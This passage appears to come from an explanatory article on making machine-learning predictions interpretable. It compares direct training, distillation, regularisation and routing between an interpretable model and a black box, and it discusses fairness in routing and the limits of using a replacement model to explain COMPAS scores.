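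Routing can also be unfair. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) tested four hybrid methods on three data sets. When the system sent many cases to each model, some demographic groups got interpretable decisions much more often than others. In methods that search for the best possible hybrid, limiting the difference between groups reduced this gap with little effect on accuracy.

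### Choosing between the four options

| Option | What the user can rely on | Where accuracy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Train *g* directly and use it alone | Exact reasons for every prediction | Wherever *g* can't express a useful pattern |
| Distil *f* into *g* and use *g* | Exact reasons for *g*'s predictions, but not for *f*'s | In the same places, and wherever *g* copies *f*'s mistakes |
| Keep both, with a regulariser | *f*'s measured accuracy, and *g*'s account as far as tests on altered inputs support it | In *f*, as λ removes patterns that *g* can't express |
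| Route cases between them | Exact reasons for cases sent to *g*, and only measured accuracy for the rest | Among cases sent to *g* that *f* would have got right |

The directly trained *g* makes sense to fit first, because it usually takes little compute and gives a baseline for the other options. If *f* is only slightly more accurate, *g* is better used alone, especially when people need to contest individual decisions. For example, an applicant refused credit can then check the rule that produced the refusal.

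If *f* is much more accurate than *g*, the choice depends on which cases *f* predicts better. Routing works well if those cases belong to a group that designers can identify in advance. If *f* is better on most cases, routing many of them to *g* would lose much of that advantage. A regulariser with a small weight is then more attractive, because the first gains in agreement tend to reduce accuracy the least. If even a small loss of accuracy is unacceptable, the designer can leave *f* unchanged and present a surrogate as a summary of it.

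For images, a small tree or linear model of the raw pixels is rarely as accurate as a black box. Rudin points instead to networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, and reports that they were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. FLINT's interpreter could also serve as the final model, though its explanations are exact only for the step from attributes to prediction.

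An interpretable replacement doesn't help someone who needs to know how an existing system made its decisions. The three rules for predicting re-arrest could replace COMPAS in future cases, but they can't be used to explain why COMPAS gave a defendant a high score.
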